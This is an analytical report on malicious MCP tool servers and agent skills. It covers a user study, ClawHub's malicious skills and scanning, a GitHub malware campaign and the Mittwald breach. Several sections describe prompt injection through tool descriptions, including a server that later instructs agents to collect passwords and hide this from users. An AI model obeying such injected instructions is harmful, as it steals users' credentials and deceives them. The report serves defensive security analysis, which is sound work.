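If directories don't check servers, users have to. To test how well users do this, Song and colleagues built an imitation directory of 13 servers (12, according to their introduction). Four were malicious, one for each type of attack in the study. These four looked legitimate but contained subtle signs of their purpose. For example, one offered weather information but had a hidden function to steal the user's access keys.

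The 20 participants were mostly developers, researchers and students, and 18 were already somewhat familiar with MCP. They first chose servers for a trip-planning agent, without any warning that some were malicious. They chose 3.15 servers on average, and 15 participants picked at least one malicious server.

The study's design made that result likely. Four of the 13 servers were malicious, so someone who picked three at random would include a malicious one about 71% of the time, close to the 75% in the study. The participants evidently did not screen for safety, and one reported concentrating on what the servers could do. The study can't show how often users of a real directory install malware, because that depends on the share of its servers that are malicious, which is surely far below four in 13.

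In the next task, which was a better test of skill, the researchers told participants that four servers were malicious and asked them to find those four. Only one person found all four, and eight found none. The average was 1.15, slightly less than the 1.23 expected from naming four servers at random. The comparison is rough, since some participants may have named fewer than four, but the warning did not help most of them. Fourteen had examined the source code, so they weren't relying on appearances alone.

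The six participants whose work included security found an average of 2.2 malicious servers, compared with 0.7 for the other 14. One of the six found none. The groups are too small to show how large the advantage is, but the difference supports the idea that a trained reviewer could catch servers that most users would miss.

Finally, the researchers identified the four malicious servers and asked how each attack worked. Nobody explained all four correctly, and only one person explained the rug pull.

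Three participants asked language models to read the code. The models picked out suspicious functions in two of the malicious servers, but one participant found that they mistook hostile instructions in a tool description for legitimate ones. The models dated from the first half of 2025, and current ones may do better. A directory could use language models to screen every submission for much less than human reviewers would cost.

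In interviews, 16 of the 20 participants said the directories should act as gatekeepers. At least 14 said star ratings, verified icons or security assurances increased their trust and made them less watchful. A careless "safe" label can therefore do more harm than no label, because people who trust it stop looking for problems. The participant who had found all four malicious servers was hardly more careful in everyday use, and described checking a client's warnings the first couple of times and then approving everything by default.

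### Open listing or review before listing

The MCP project had reasons to keep its registry open. Several directories already existed when the registry began, and the launch announcement stressed that the project did not want to replace them. The project also expected different users to need different selections. A bank might want a private list of a few dozen approved servers, while a hobbyist might want everything. With one open list, a publisher submits a server once, each directory can apply its own standards to the same record, and a removal can start in one place.

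A small team could not review every server anyway. Kraishan's comparison covered 8,900 servers in the registry. At an hour per server, the four people in the April charter would each need more than a year of full-time work to review them all once, and many of the servers would have changed by then. The charter also forbids the group to choose between servers on behalf of clients or users. This is sensible because one of the group's leads works for PulseMCP, which runs its own directory, and a power to refuse servers would soon raise questions about favouritism.

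Automatic scanning would be faster, but Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, shows how little the scanners agree. He cites *Rethinking MCP Security*, a July 2026 study that ran existing scanners on 64,611 servers. The scanners marked 96.89% as risky, and the researchers judged the warnings unreliable. Schipper's own scanner put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. A registry that refused every server with a warning would list almost no servers if it used the study's scanners, and about two thirds of them if it used Schipper's.

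People who favour review before listing can answer that an imperfect check is better than none. Siman Tov Bustan cites Bouncer, a scanner Google ran on Android apps in 2012. Researchers got malware past it, but attackers still had to work to evade it. The NuGet team member argued that trustworthiness is one of the main things a public registry can offer. The study by Song and colleagues suggests that users can't make up for a missing review, even when told how many bad servers to look for.

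With a remote server, however, the reviewer can only test the tools and read their descriptions, and must trust the operator about the rest. Each update also makes an earlier approval less reliable, so a directory that reviews servers has to keep reviewing them, as Anthropic promises to do for its own directory.

Accepting unreviewed servers into the Official MCP Registry is therefore defensible, provided that the directories nearer to users check them. OX's results suggest that most don't. Closing the registry to unreviewed servers would do little about this, because both tests showed that directories also accept submissions directly. Directories would help more by checking what a scanner can't judge, such as whether the publisher is connected to the company in the server's name and whether the README matches the code.

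They could also be more exact about what they have checked. Schipper complains that security scores almost never show when nobody has read the source code. A label could give the date of the check, the version checked, and whether a person or a program did it. That would be less reassuring than "safe to use", but users could see if a server had changed since its last check, or if the directory had never looked at the code.

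## ClawHub's user reports and daily scans

ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. It distributes skills rather than tool servers. A skill is a bundle of written instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular task. ClawHub has tried two checks that the Official MCP Registry lacks: a report button with a fixed effect and an automatic scan of every submission. It is relevant here because OpenClaw has documented its reporting rules in detail.

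ClawHub stores the skills it lists, so it can stop new downloads, as a package registry can. An installed skill has the agent's access to files, accounts and the command line, so a malicious one can do about as much harm as a malicious local server.

### The malicious skills of early 2026

At the start of 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. In late January, Oren Yomtov of Koi, the company that had exposed postmark-mcp, used an OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 of its skills. SC Media reports that the audit found 341 malicious skills and linked 335 of them to one campaign. According to The Hacker News, these posed as ordinary tools, such as a cryptocurrency tracker, but had a fake prerequisite that installed Atomic Stealer on Apple computers. Atomic Stealer takes saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

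Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February. The next day VirusTotal (2026), Google's service for checking files for malware, reported that one publisher, hightower6eu, had uploaded at least 314 skills, all malicious. ClawHub had no report button at the time. The Hacker News reported that OpenClaw added one after researchers had found hundreds of malicious skills.

Other researchers soon published very different totals. *ClawdPwned* audited OpenClaw's skills against a standard list of risks, *Technical Report* (2026) described a scan by Snyk, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cited a count by the security company Antiy. Months later, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger catalogue in *From Instructions to Exploits*, and Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) published the marketplace's own verdicts in *ClawHub Security Signals*. Koc and several co-authors work for OpenClaw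 or the chipmaker Nvidia.

| Date | Count by | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late January 2026 | Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Early 2026 | *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |
| Early February | Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| By 5 February | Antiy | Not given | 1,184 | Unknown |
| Later update | Koi or Bitdefender | Over 10,700 | 824 or more | About 7.7% |
| 20 April | Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
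| 31 May | Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

The share of malicious skills fell mostly because the catalogue grew. Between Koi's audit and the April snapshot, the catalogue became 23 times larger, while the number of malicious skills less than doubled. Two publishers accounted for 88% of the 627 skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed as malicious. One of them, hightower6eu, had 354, only 40 more than VirusTotal had counted on 2 February. More than half of the April total therefore came from a publisher already exposed in the first wave.

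Differences in method explain some of the remaining gap between the counts. Snyk's 76 is a minimum because its researchers confirmed each case by hand and did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged. *ClawdPwned* examined a catalogue almost as large as Koi's but judged only 49 skills likely malicious. Either it missed most of what Koi found, or it used a copy of the catalogue that lacked those skills.

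Antiy's count of 1,184 is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Koi had audited every listed skill about a week earlier and found 341 malicious ones, and *SoK* (2026) reports that VirusTotal analyzed just over 3,000 skills in total. Antiy may have included deleted skills or counted several versions of the same skill, or attackers may have uploaded hundreds more in those few days. Antiy also attributed 677 skills to a single account, far more than anyone else found for one publisher. The source of the 824 count is also uncertain. Koc and colleagues credit Koi, while *ASTELD* (2026) credits the antivirus company Bitdefender.

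It is unclear how long the skills stayed up. The campaign's uploads date from the last days of January, so Koi exposed it within about a week. The April snapshot still contained hightower6eu's skills, eleven weeks after VirusTotal had named the account, but users may not have been able to install them, since ClawHub had begun refusing downloads of skills it judged malicious. The 552 skills from the two largest publishers had probably gone by 31 May, when ClawHub's own count was 206, too low to include them unless its scanners had misjudged most of them. They had certainly gone by 15 July, when only 23 of the 627 skills remained identifiable in the registry. ClawHub labelled 19 of those malicious and four suspicious.

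### How a report worked in February 2026

OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026), a documentation page dated 2 February, describes the original reporting procedure. Any signed-in user could report a skill but had to give a reason, which ClawHub recorded. Each user could have at most 20 active reports at a time.

ClawHub automatically hid any skill with more than three unique reports, presumably meaning reports from different users. Moderators could still see hidden skills and restore them, delete them or ban users. Anyone who abused the report button could lose their account.

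Automatic hiding meant that ClawHub could hide a dangerous skill when no moderator was available, but also that it would sometimes hide a skill before anyone had checked whether the reports were true. The page set no deadline for that check. It directed people who wanted to help moderate to OpenClaw's Discord server.

### Four honest users and four false accounts

Suppose a skill that sorts invoices also sends them to a stranger. If three users report it, the skill stays on ClawHub until a moderator looks at the reports. Once a fourth user reports it, ClawHub immediately hides it from new users, but installed copies remain.

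A competitor could get a legitimate skill hidden as quickly as a malicious one by opening four accounts and reporting it from each. The rule requiring accounts to be a week old applied to publishing, and OpenClaw's page gave no minimum age for accounts that only reported skills. The publisher would then have to wait for a moderator, and the competitor would risk losing four free accounts.

The cap of 20 reports per account limits this attack only slightly. Four accounts can file 80 reports, enough to hide 20 skills, and each additional account adds enough reports to hide five more. At that rate, 572 false accounts could have hidden every skill that Koi audited. Attackers can also use false accounts to praise skills. Those behind the January campaign inflated download counts and ratings, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*.

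The cap also restricts honest users. Yomtov could have reported only 20 of the 341 skills at once, and his reports alone would not have hidden any of them. Hiding hightower6eu's 314 skills through user reports would have taken 1,256 reports from at least 63 people, whereas a moderator could hide them all by banning one account. User reports are therefore better suited to a single bad skill than to bulk uploads, which were the main problem when OpenClaw introduced reporting.

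A higher threshold would make false reporting harder but also leave malicious skills up for longer. Suppose one user in 50 notices the theft and reports it, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that enough users report the skill for ClawHub to hide it.

| Reports needed | False accounts needed | Chance with 100 users | Chance with 500 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 60% | Over 99% |
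| 4 (ClawHub's rule) | 4 | 14% | 99% |
| 10 | 10 | Under 0.1% | 54% |

If the threshold rises from four reports to ten, the competitor needs only six more free accounts, but hundreds more people have to install the skill before honest reports reach the threshold. The threshold therefore gives little protection against fake accounts unless accounts are hard to get. ClawHub could have required reporters to have older accounts, or given more weight to users whose earlier reports had proved correct.

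Fast review would help with both errors. If a moderator read every report within an hour, a malicious skill could be removed without waiting for a fourth report, and a harmless one taken down by mistake would be restored the same day.

### The reporting rules now in force

Under the current rules, in OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, any signed-in user can still report a skill, and the rules now cover plugins and packages too. Proper grounds for a report include malicious listings, misleading descriptions, suspicious installation instructions, impersonation and undeclared requests for credentials or permissions. Users who abuse reporting can still face action against their accounts.

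OpenClaw directs users to report a security flaw in an otherwise honest skill to the publisher or the source repository rather than to ClawHub, because ClawHub doesn't repair other people's code. The Official MCP Registry makes much the same distinction between malware and flawed servers.

The page no longer mentions the cap of 20 or the threshold of more than three, and it does not say whether ClawHub still hides skills automatically after enough reports. If ClawHub does, keeping the number private makes an attack somewhat harder to plan. But honest users can't tell whether their report will have any effect before a moderator reads it.

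Tessl's *ClawHub Moderation* reproduces OpenClaw's staff instructions for reviewing user reports. A moderator lists the open reports, picks one, marks it as confirmed and chooses to hide the skill, adding a note. One report is enough if the moderator agrees with it. The staff tool has no separate command for hiding a skill, so a moderator using it must start from a report.

The instructions are themselves a skill for an agent that carries out moderation commands. The agent must show the exact command and get a person's confirmation before it changes anything, unless the person has already approved it. Tessl displays a Snyk security rating of high risk next to the skill, with advice not to use it without review. The rating is reasonable for a program that can ban users, but it doesn't indicate whether the skill is malicious.

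### How the VirusTotal scans worked

Reports depend on someone installing a skill and noticing a problem, but a scan can stop the skill before that. Within about a week of Koi's disclosure, OpenClaw had arranged for VirusTotal to check everything on ClawHub, a change that *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) covered on 9 February.

According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub first packed the skill's files into a ZIP archive, together with a small file about the publisher and earlier versions. It used fixed compression and timestamps so that the same contents always produced the same archive. It then computed a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the archive changes.

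ClawHub looked up the archive's fingerprint in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal had already analysed that exact archive, ClawHub could use the stored verdict. Otherwise, it uploaded the archive for a new scan. Because the archive included details of the publisher, a copy of a malicious skill published under another account would presumably have a different fingerprint and need a new scan.

The new scan included Code Insight, a VirusTotal feature that runs on Google's Gemini model. The model read the skill's main instruction file and any scripts that file referred to, then summarized what the skill actually did, such as downloading outside code, reading sensitive data or pushing the agent into unsafe actions. This went further than matching files against known malware, which would miss a newly written theft program.

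ClawHub acted on the model's verdict without human review. It approved skills judged benign, put warnings on those judged suspicious but left them available, and blocked downloads of those judged malicious. A publisher who disagreed could email OpenClaw.

ClawHub also rescanned every active skill once a day. Each update to a skill already counted as a new version with its own scan, so the daily scan usually covered files that had not changed. Rescanning them was useful because VirusTotal might identify a program in Monday's skill as a password stealer only on Thursday. But if a skill loaded instructions from a website, its publisher could change them without altering any file on ClawHub. A rescan might flag the risk of loading instructions this way, but it could not check what the website would serve the next day.

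OpenClaw called the scans "not a silver bullet" and warned that harmful instructions in plain language would not match any known malware.

### What got past the scans

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026. By then ClawHub was also using its own review system, ClawScan. In June Unit 42 reported five malicious skills that were still available to download despite both checks.

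Three of them delivered programs that steal data from Macs. A fourth posed as a financial adviser and sent users through links that earned its publisher a commission. The fifth had agents pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its operator buy a new token before anyone else.

Two of the three stealers appeared on 17 May and followed the same pattern as more than 300 skills from January, yet ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. The security company JFrog had publicly exposed the third in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. Either nobody told ClawHub or nobody there acted on the finding. After Unit 42 reported all five, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

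Unit 42 did not say how many skills it had examined, so the five it reported are a minimum. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which has a commercial interest in the subject and whose products now include Koi's. Still, OpenClaw removed all five skills, which supports the findings.

The two money-making skills are hard for malware scanners to catch because they need not contain any malware. The problem is who benefits from the advice or the trade. A user who sees the same broker recommended every time might become suspicious before a scanner flags the skill, which is a good reason to keep a report button alongside the scans.

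Koc and colleagues measured how often ClawHub's three scanners flagged the same skills on 31 May. The scanners were VirusTotal; a program that searches code for dangerous patterns; and SkillSpector, an Nvidia tool that examines a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills. Of those, 82% were flagged by just one scanner, and only 468 skills were flagged by all three.

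ClawScan, which at that time used an OpenAI model, weighed the three results and the publisher's history and gave the final verdict. It judged 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these, so a marketplace that relied on it alone would have missed the other 56. Fifty of the 206 had no flag from any of the three scanners. These figures compare automatic judgements, and no person had established which were right.

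ClawScan also marked 25,504 skills, or 37.8%, as suspicious. At five minutes each, one person would need more than 2,100 hours to review them. One of these skills was a controller for Roku televisions by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It performed its stated function, but it also accepted commands through channels that its description did not properly disclose. Koc and colleagues attribute the warning to poor disclosure, not malice.

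OpenClaw has since reduced VirusTotal's role. By about May, VirusTotal's model-written verdict could no longer hide a skill by itself, according to OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*. IT Brief UK reported that from June, ClawScan gave its verdict before a skill was published. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* still listed VirusTotal as a source of evidence in September, but by late November OpenClaw had dropped it, leaving SkillSpector, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, and ClawScan's own analysis. The page also no longer mentions daily rescans, though staff can order a rescan of a particular skill.

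The audit now gives two ratings. The risk level describes how much power a skill has when used as intended, and the audit status indicates how users should respond. A skill that publishes articles might be rated "Medium" risk and "Review" because it can act through the user's account, even if it isn't malicious. These ratings are more informative than the "safe to use" label that Glama gave its test server, although a "Pass" can still be wrong.

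OpenClaw has published ClawScan, and pkg.go.dev, a catalogue of software written in the Go language, has instructions for running ClawHub's checks on a local copy of a skill. Honest publishers can use the checks to fix problems before they submit a skill, but attackers can run them too, so a pass is weaker evidence about a publisher who had reason to prepare for it. Other marketplaces have similar trouble with scans. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that a fake skill remained on skills.sh in November after passing three scans.

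### Holds, bans and appeals

Hiding one skill does little to stop a publisher with hundreds. By about May, ClawHub had a stronger measure called a moderation hold, which applied to a publisher's whole account. If the code-pattern scanner flagged one upload as malicious, ClawHub automatically hid all of that publisher's skills, including any uploaded later. A single detection could therefore have hidden all 354 of hightower6eu's skills without the 1,416 user reports otherwise needed.

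If an honest publisher had 50 skills, one mistaken match could hide all 50 from public view, whereas four false reports would hide only one. An administrator could lift the hold, which restored the skills it had hidden but not those hidden for other reasons. The current rules reserve holds for "severe findings or policy issues" and allow ClawHub to hold a single listing instead of the whole account.

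According to the staff instructions, a ban hides the user's skills, deletes their comments and cancels the access tokens their programs use to connect to ClawHub. Only an administrator can reverse a ban. Reversing it restores the skills that the ban hid but not the cancelled tokens, so the user has to set up new ones.

ClawHub can now ban some publishers without a moderator. It checks publishers every day for signs of abuse and can automatically warn any publisher who reaches a set threshold. If the publisher still meets the threshold at the first check after the warning's deadline, ClawHub may act against the account automatically. It leaves weaker signs out of this process. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* did not yet describe these checks in June.

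The warning gives an honest publisher time to correct a mistake. It would be too slow to stop a password stealer, which ClawHub has to catch through its audits, holds or user reports. OpenClaw does not publish the signs it looks for or the level that triggers a ban. If user reports are among those signs, someone filing reports from fake accounts could threaten a publisher's whole account as well as a single skill. The staff tool includes a command to "remediate" automatic bans, which suggests that OpenClaw expected some of them to need correcting.

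The appeals process has changed several times. In February, publishers wrote to a general security address. By about May, they could request a new scan with a single command, and some could appeal from the hidden skill's page, according to OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*. Since June, people whose ban prevents them from signing in have been able to use a separate appeal form.

Under the current rules, a publisher whose skill a scanner has judged malicious is supposed to download the scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version. This works well for an honest publisher who forgot to declare a permission, but it is less useful when the scanner is wrong and there is nothing to fix. The rules set no deadline for answering an appeal, so a publisher can't know how long a hidden skill will stay hidden.

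People who have already installed a malicious skill get less help from these rules. The moderation page tells users not to install a hidden skill, but it doesn't mention notifying those who already have it. In OpenClaw's *Security*, the project promises to disclose failures of ClawHub itself if malicious content reached users as a result, or if users need to change their credentials. It is unclear whether a malicious skill passing the scans would by itself count as such a failure. Unit 42 found that some of the early skills set up scheduled tasks on the user's computer that kept running after the user removed the skill.

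## Malicious servers spread through GitHub

Many tool servers reach users without a marketplace such as ClawHub. A user finds a project on GitHub, clones its repository (copies the whole project to disk) and adds a line to the client's settings that starts the copy. GitHub is then the only company that can stop new users from downloading the server.

Apiiro, an application security company, exposed an operation of this kind on 26 November 2026 and named it MIOU, after labels in the malware. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), 36 of the operation's repositories were live when Apiiro reported it, including trading bots, wallet tools and two tool servers. The tool servers posed as helpers for Lighter and Aster, cryptocurrency exchanges whose traders earn points towards token giveaways. They offered to check a wallet's trading volume, points and whether it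 qualified for a giveaway.

### What happened when a client started the server

The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes Apiiro's test of a malicious server on an isolated Windows machine. As soon as the server started, its main function began a hidden background task. The server installed the packages it needed, and after about 18 seconds, before the agent had called any tool, it fetched an encrypted program and loaded it into memory. A later start reached the same point in about 7 seconds.

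The program, which Apiiro calls Beretta after a name in its code, steals data from about 200 browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and other applications. The attack also put a clipboard hijacker on the disk. When the user copies a cryptocurrency address, the hijacker replaces it with one of the attackers' addresses, which the user then pastes into the payment form. The hijacker's file is disguised as part of Microsoft's Edge browser and runs separately from the tool server, so deleting the server doesn't remove it.

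Package scanners missed all this because the attackers published nothing on npm or PyPI. A scanner that checks a server's name against a list such as OSV had no package to look up. It could have checked the ordinary packages the server installed, but the harmful code was in the cloned repository and the program it fetched.

Directory moderation didn't help either, because the attackers reached their victims through GitHub's search, and even perfect moderation only protects people who use the directory.

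Approval prompts for tool calls came too late, and a log of tool calls would still have been empty. Some clients show the launch command before they start a new server, but here the user would have seen the same command they had just copied from the project's instructions. The attack needed no hostile tool description, so a client that compared descriptions would have found no change. A sandbox would have been more useful, because a server that could not read the browser's files or write outside its own folder could have stolen much less.

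### Faked popularity

Apiiro tried 54 GitHub searches that a developer might run, and a MIOU repository came first in 18 of them. Apiiro chose the searches, so this rate can't be generalized to all GitHub searches. But a developer looking for this kind of tool had a good chance of seeing the attackers' version first.

The repositories also looked popular. GitHub users can star a project, which works as a public vote, or fork it, which copies it to their own account. Apiiro found that 1,319 accounts had starred, forked or posted on the repositories it measured. Of these, 1,222 (93%) looked as if somebody had created them in batches, and some of the other 97 may also have been fake. A bot had written 26,407 of the 26,511 commits (recorded changes to the code).

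Stars and forks are very weak evidence that an unfamiliar project is safe. An attacker can use a batch of free accounts to imitate the thousand users that an honest developer may need years to attract. Recent activity is no better as evidence, since a program can change a file every hour. A high share of commits by bots doesn't prove malice. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser found signs of AI bots among the contributors to 8.3% of the tool server repositories they studied.

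Looking outside GitHub for confirmation that a project is safe may not help. *From Stars to Upvotes* (Check Point Research, 2026) describes another clipboard hijacker whose promoters used fake accounts on GitHub and SourceForge, a YouTube channel with AI-generated narrators, and articles on legitimate news sites.

A link from the exchange's own website would be harder to fake. ThreatRoundup advises people to add servers only from the vendor's own GitHub organisation or from a registry with verified publishers. Following this advice would have kept out both MIOU servers, but it would also exclude many legitimate servers by independent developers.

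GitHub can do more about false popularity than its users can. It presumably knows when and how each account registered, and it could ignore batch-created accounts when ranking repositories in search results. That would lower the ranking of malicious repositories that nobody has reported yet.

### What the $49,900 counts

The clipboard hijacker contained 23 of the attackers' wallet addresses. Apiiro estimated that these addresses received about $49,900 at 16 November prices, excluding transfers between the attackers' own wallets. The first payments arrived in February.

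As The Hacker News points out, this is money received, not victims' losses. It leaves out whatever the attackers took with the passwords and wallet keys that Beretta stole. They probably used some of the stolen keys, because three other wallets received just enough cryptocurrency to cover transaction fees and somebody emptied them within three minutes.

The $49,900 also doesn't measure how much damage the two tool servers did. The operation had 34 other live repositories, and the same hijacker may have reached most of its victims through those. Apiiro did not publish the number of victims.

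### What GitHub removed

GitHub had removed 17 repositories by 26 November, the day Apiiro published. If those were among the 36 that Apiiro had found live, 19 were still up. It is unclear whether the two tool servers were still up. The attackers were still adding repositories on 28 November.

Seven months earlier, on 23 April, Oliver Zehentleitner had reported part of the operation to ThreatFox, a public database of addresses and files that attackers use. The ThreatFox (2026) entry lists an address that delivered the operation's malware and links to Zehentleitner's write-up. Its tags indicate that the attackers were imitating other people's GitHub projects. Apiiro later connected the two campaigns because the loader from April unpacked to the same build of Beretta.

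ThreatFox labelled the malware StealC, a password stealer that criminals can buy. Apiiro disagrees, because Beretta uses different encryption and a different settings format. A company that searched its machines for traces of StealC could have missed Beretta. The wrong label did not make the domain in Zehentleitner's entry, nailproxy, any less useful, because it was one of two domains from which the November repositories fetched their malware.

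So a company that blocked the domain in April would have stopped some of the later downloads, but not all. The attackers also used a second domain, and the code in 29 of the 36 repositories could fall back on IP addresses at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. A firewall can't easily block those addresses without also blocking legitimate sites.

Cloudflare was better placed than GitHub to stop the malware, since the malware passed through its network. If Cloudflare had blocked that traffic, copies that users had cloned but not yet started could not have downloaded the malware. GitHub can't disable copies that users have already cloned. It is unclear whether anyone asked Cloudflare to block the traffic, or whether Zehentleitner's findings reached GitHub's staff.

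Other cases from 2026 suggest that GitHub's response varies widely. *The rise of malicious repositories on GitHub* (2026), a developer's account, describes a fake project that was still online as of a 15 March update, although the developer had reported it to GitHub and attached a VirusTotal report. The security company Arctic Wolf traced 292 fake repositories from a campaign that began in late June, and GitHub had taken down all but 78 by the time of the analysis.

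GitHub can also act quickly. On 5 June an intruder used a contributor's account to add malicious code to one of Microsoft's projects. GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations that same day, according to *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026). But GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which owned all 73 repositories and wanted the attack stopped. MIOU's repositories belonged to strangers, so GitHub first had to find them and decide that they were malicious.

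### Scanning GitHub for malicious servers

GitHub could look for malicious servers itself instead of waiting for reports. VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) describes an early attempt to do this from outside GitHub. In June 2025, a VirusTotal employee searched GitHub for MCP-related terms. A scoring program then discarded projects that only mentioned the protocol, which left 17,845 likely tool servers.

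Code Insight, the VirusTotal feature later used to analyze ClawHub's skills, examined each project as a whole using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. VirusTotal first prompted the model for a verdict and a list of security flaws, but after a few hundred projects it had too many flaws to deal with. VirusTotal then instructed the model to look only for signs of deliberate malice and to explain its reasoning. Code Insight marked 1,408 projects, about 8%, as likely malicious.

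VirusTotal checked some of these by hand and found many false alarms. Some projects were security researchers' demonstrations. Others were tiny practice programs without basic protections, which the model had flagged on the grounds that no sane developer would publish such code by accident. In one case it labeled a dangerous function, combined with code that gathered sensitive data, as characteristic of an intentional backdoor. VirusTotal thought careless AI-assisted programming was a more likely explanation for such code.

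VirusTotal didn't publish how many of the 1,408 flagged were malicious, so the 8% is not an estimate of how common malicious servers are. Checking all 1,408 projects at 15 minutes each would take one person about 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks. If GitHub had deleted everything the model flagged, it would have removed projects by researchers and beginners along with any by thieves.

Oliveira and Fiser more recently found a similar problem with security flaws. They used AI to examine more than 19,000 tool server repositories, and only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities it identified were exploitable, so someone has to rule out about 23 false leads for each real one.

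A scan of this kind might well have caught MIOU, whose servers started a hidden task and ran a program from the internet. Newer models would probably also make fewer of the mistakes that VirusTotal described. GitHub could use its account data to decide which flagged projects its staff read first, starting with those whose stars came from batch-created accounts. Staff would then read most beginners' practice programs last, since few people star them.

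### The Oura copy and the Deadbugz proposals

A scanner that reads only source code would have missed a fake server for the Oura ring, which tracks its wearer's sleep and health. The security company Straiker exposed the fake on 5 February 2026. Tomek Korbak, an AI researcher, wrote the original server, which lets an agent read data from the ring. The attackers published a copy with the same source code, but the ZIP archive that users downloaded contained an extra file. According to Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026), this file installed SmartLoader, a program that fetches other malware, which then installed StealC. It also set up scheduled tasks with names that imitated an audio driver.

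The attackers submitted the copy to MCP Market, a directory. The directory therefore had a chance to stop the operation, which was not the case with MIOU, but a reviewer would have had to open the archive as well as read the code. The malicious repository was about two months old when Straiker published its report, and the server was still on MCP Market when The Hacker News (2026) covered the case that month.

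Straiker says the attackers also created at least five fake accounts, which forked the project and appeared as contributors. Its evidence is that the accounts were new and behaved alike, and that the copy didn't credit Korbak. This is weaker than the evidence about the archive, because real people may fork a project in the same few weeks when it becomes popular, and a careless developer can copy code without crediting its author. If GitHub removed accounts on these grounds alone, it would probably ban some honest users.

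The group behind SmartLoader later ran a far larger campaign. Island, which makes a web browser for businesses, confirmed roughly 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, some posing as skills or tool servers. In Island's tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all brought up repositories from the campaign without being given a link. A person who lets an agent choose a server may therefore never see the search results or the project's page.

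In August 2026 somebody tried to get a malicious server into projects that developers already trusted. On GitHub, anyone can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request, which the project's maintainers can accept or reject. On 10 August a single account opened 23 pull requests in unrelated projects in 74 minutes. Fogel (2026) reports in *Deadbugz* that 17 of them would have added a remote server called productivity-suite to the project's MCP settings. If a maintainer had accepted one, developers who used those settings would have connected to the server without choosing it.

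The server offered to format and summarise text. After a client had made three tool calls, the server changed its tool descriptions to include instructions for the agent to look for passwords and access keys and hide this from the user. A reviewer who tried each tool once would have seen nothing wrong. Fogel, of Pillar Security, recommends pinning the descriptions. This would have exposed the change but was no use against MIOU.

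No maintainer had merged any of the 23 proposals when Pillar reviewed them. Nineteen were closed and four were still open. This doesn't show that the maintainers recognised the attack, because they may have just been rejecting unwanted changes from a stranger. Someone could also have copied a change by hand, which GitHub would not record as a merge.

All 17 proposals for the remote server pointed to the same address at a commercial hosting service, so the service could have disabled them all by shutting down that server. Four other proposals configured the client to run a hidden file on the developer's own machine, so the service could not have disabled those.

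## Honest remote servers that were compromised

An honest operator can shut down a compromised remote server for everyone. But often nobody else can see the attack, so users depend on how soon the operator notices it.

### The break-in at Mittwald

Mittwald is a German web host used mainly by agencies that build and run websites for other businesses. It offered a remote tool server that let customers' AI assistants manage hosting through mStudio, Mittwald's control panel. In October 2026 an attacker found a flaw in that server. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the incident report that Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, published on 7 November.

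The attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October. From 23 October, they behaved like an ordinary customer, opening test accounts and trying simple attacks elsewhere on the platform. On 27 October, they opened another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later.

The flaw exposed the session tokens of customers who had used the tool server. A service issues a session token after a login so that the user doesn't have to log in again, and anyone who holds the token has that user's rights. Anyone with a stolen token could therefore open every project its owner could. Two-factor authentication gave no protection, because the customer had already completed it.

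Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour in one of its systems on 4 November, eight days after the theft began. It is unclear which system or log revealed the attack. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) quotes Meyer as saying that the logs showed only seconds between some steps that would take a person much longer. Meyer took this as a sign that the attacker was using AI tools, but ordinary scripts are fast too, and Mittwald gave no other evidence.

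Speed would also have been a poor sign of an attack, because Mittwald built the server for AI assistants to work on customers' projects, and legitimate assistants act within seconds too. One machine using many customers' tokens would have been more suspicious, though an attacker can spread requests over several machines.

Customers had little chance of noticing the theft themselves. The attacker took the tokens from the server, so a customer's client would probably have logged only normal calls with normal results. Pinning the tool descriptions would not have helped, since the attacker did not need to change them.

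### What Mittwald shut down

On 4 November Mittwald locked the attacker's first account, identified the tool server as the way in and switched it off. The next day it blocked the projects that showed traces of the attacker. It also stopped new sign-ups, logins to mStudio and SSH connections, which customers use to work on their projects' files remotely. It hired outside forensic experts and informed the authorities.

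By 6 November the investigation had covered 56 compromised projects, and repeated scans had found no others. Mittwald reopened mStudio and SSH on 7 November but kept some websites blocked as a precaution.

The shutdown locked out many customers who had never used the tool server. Mittwald could shut everything down because it owned the whole platform, whereas a directory could only have delisted the server. Delisting would not have disabled the stolen tokens, which worked in mStudio without the tool server.

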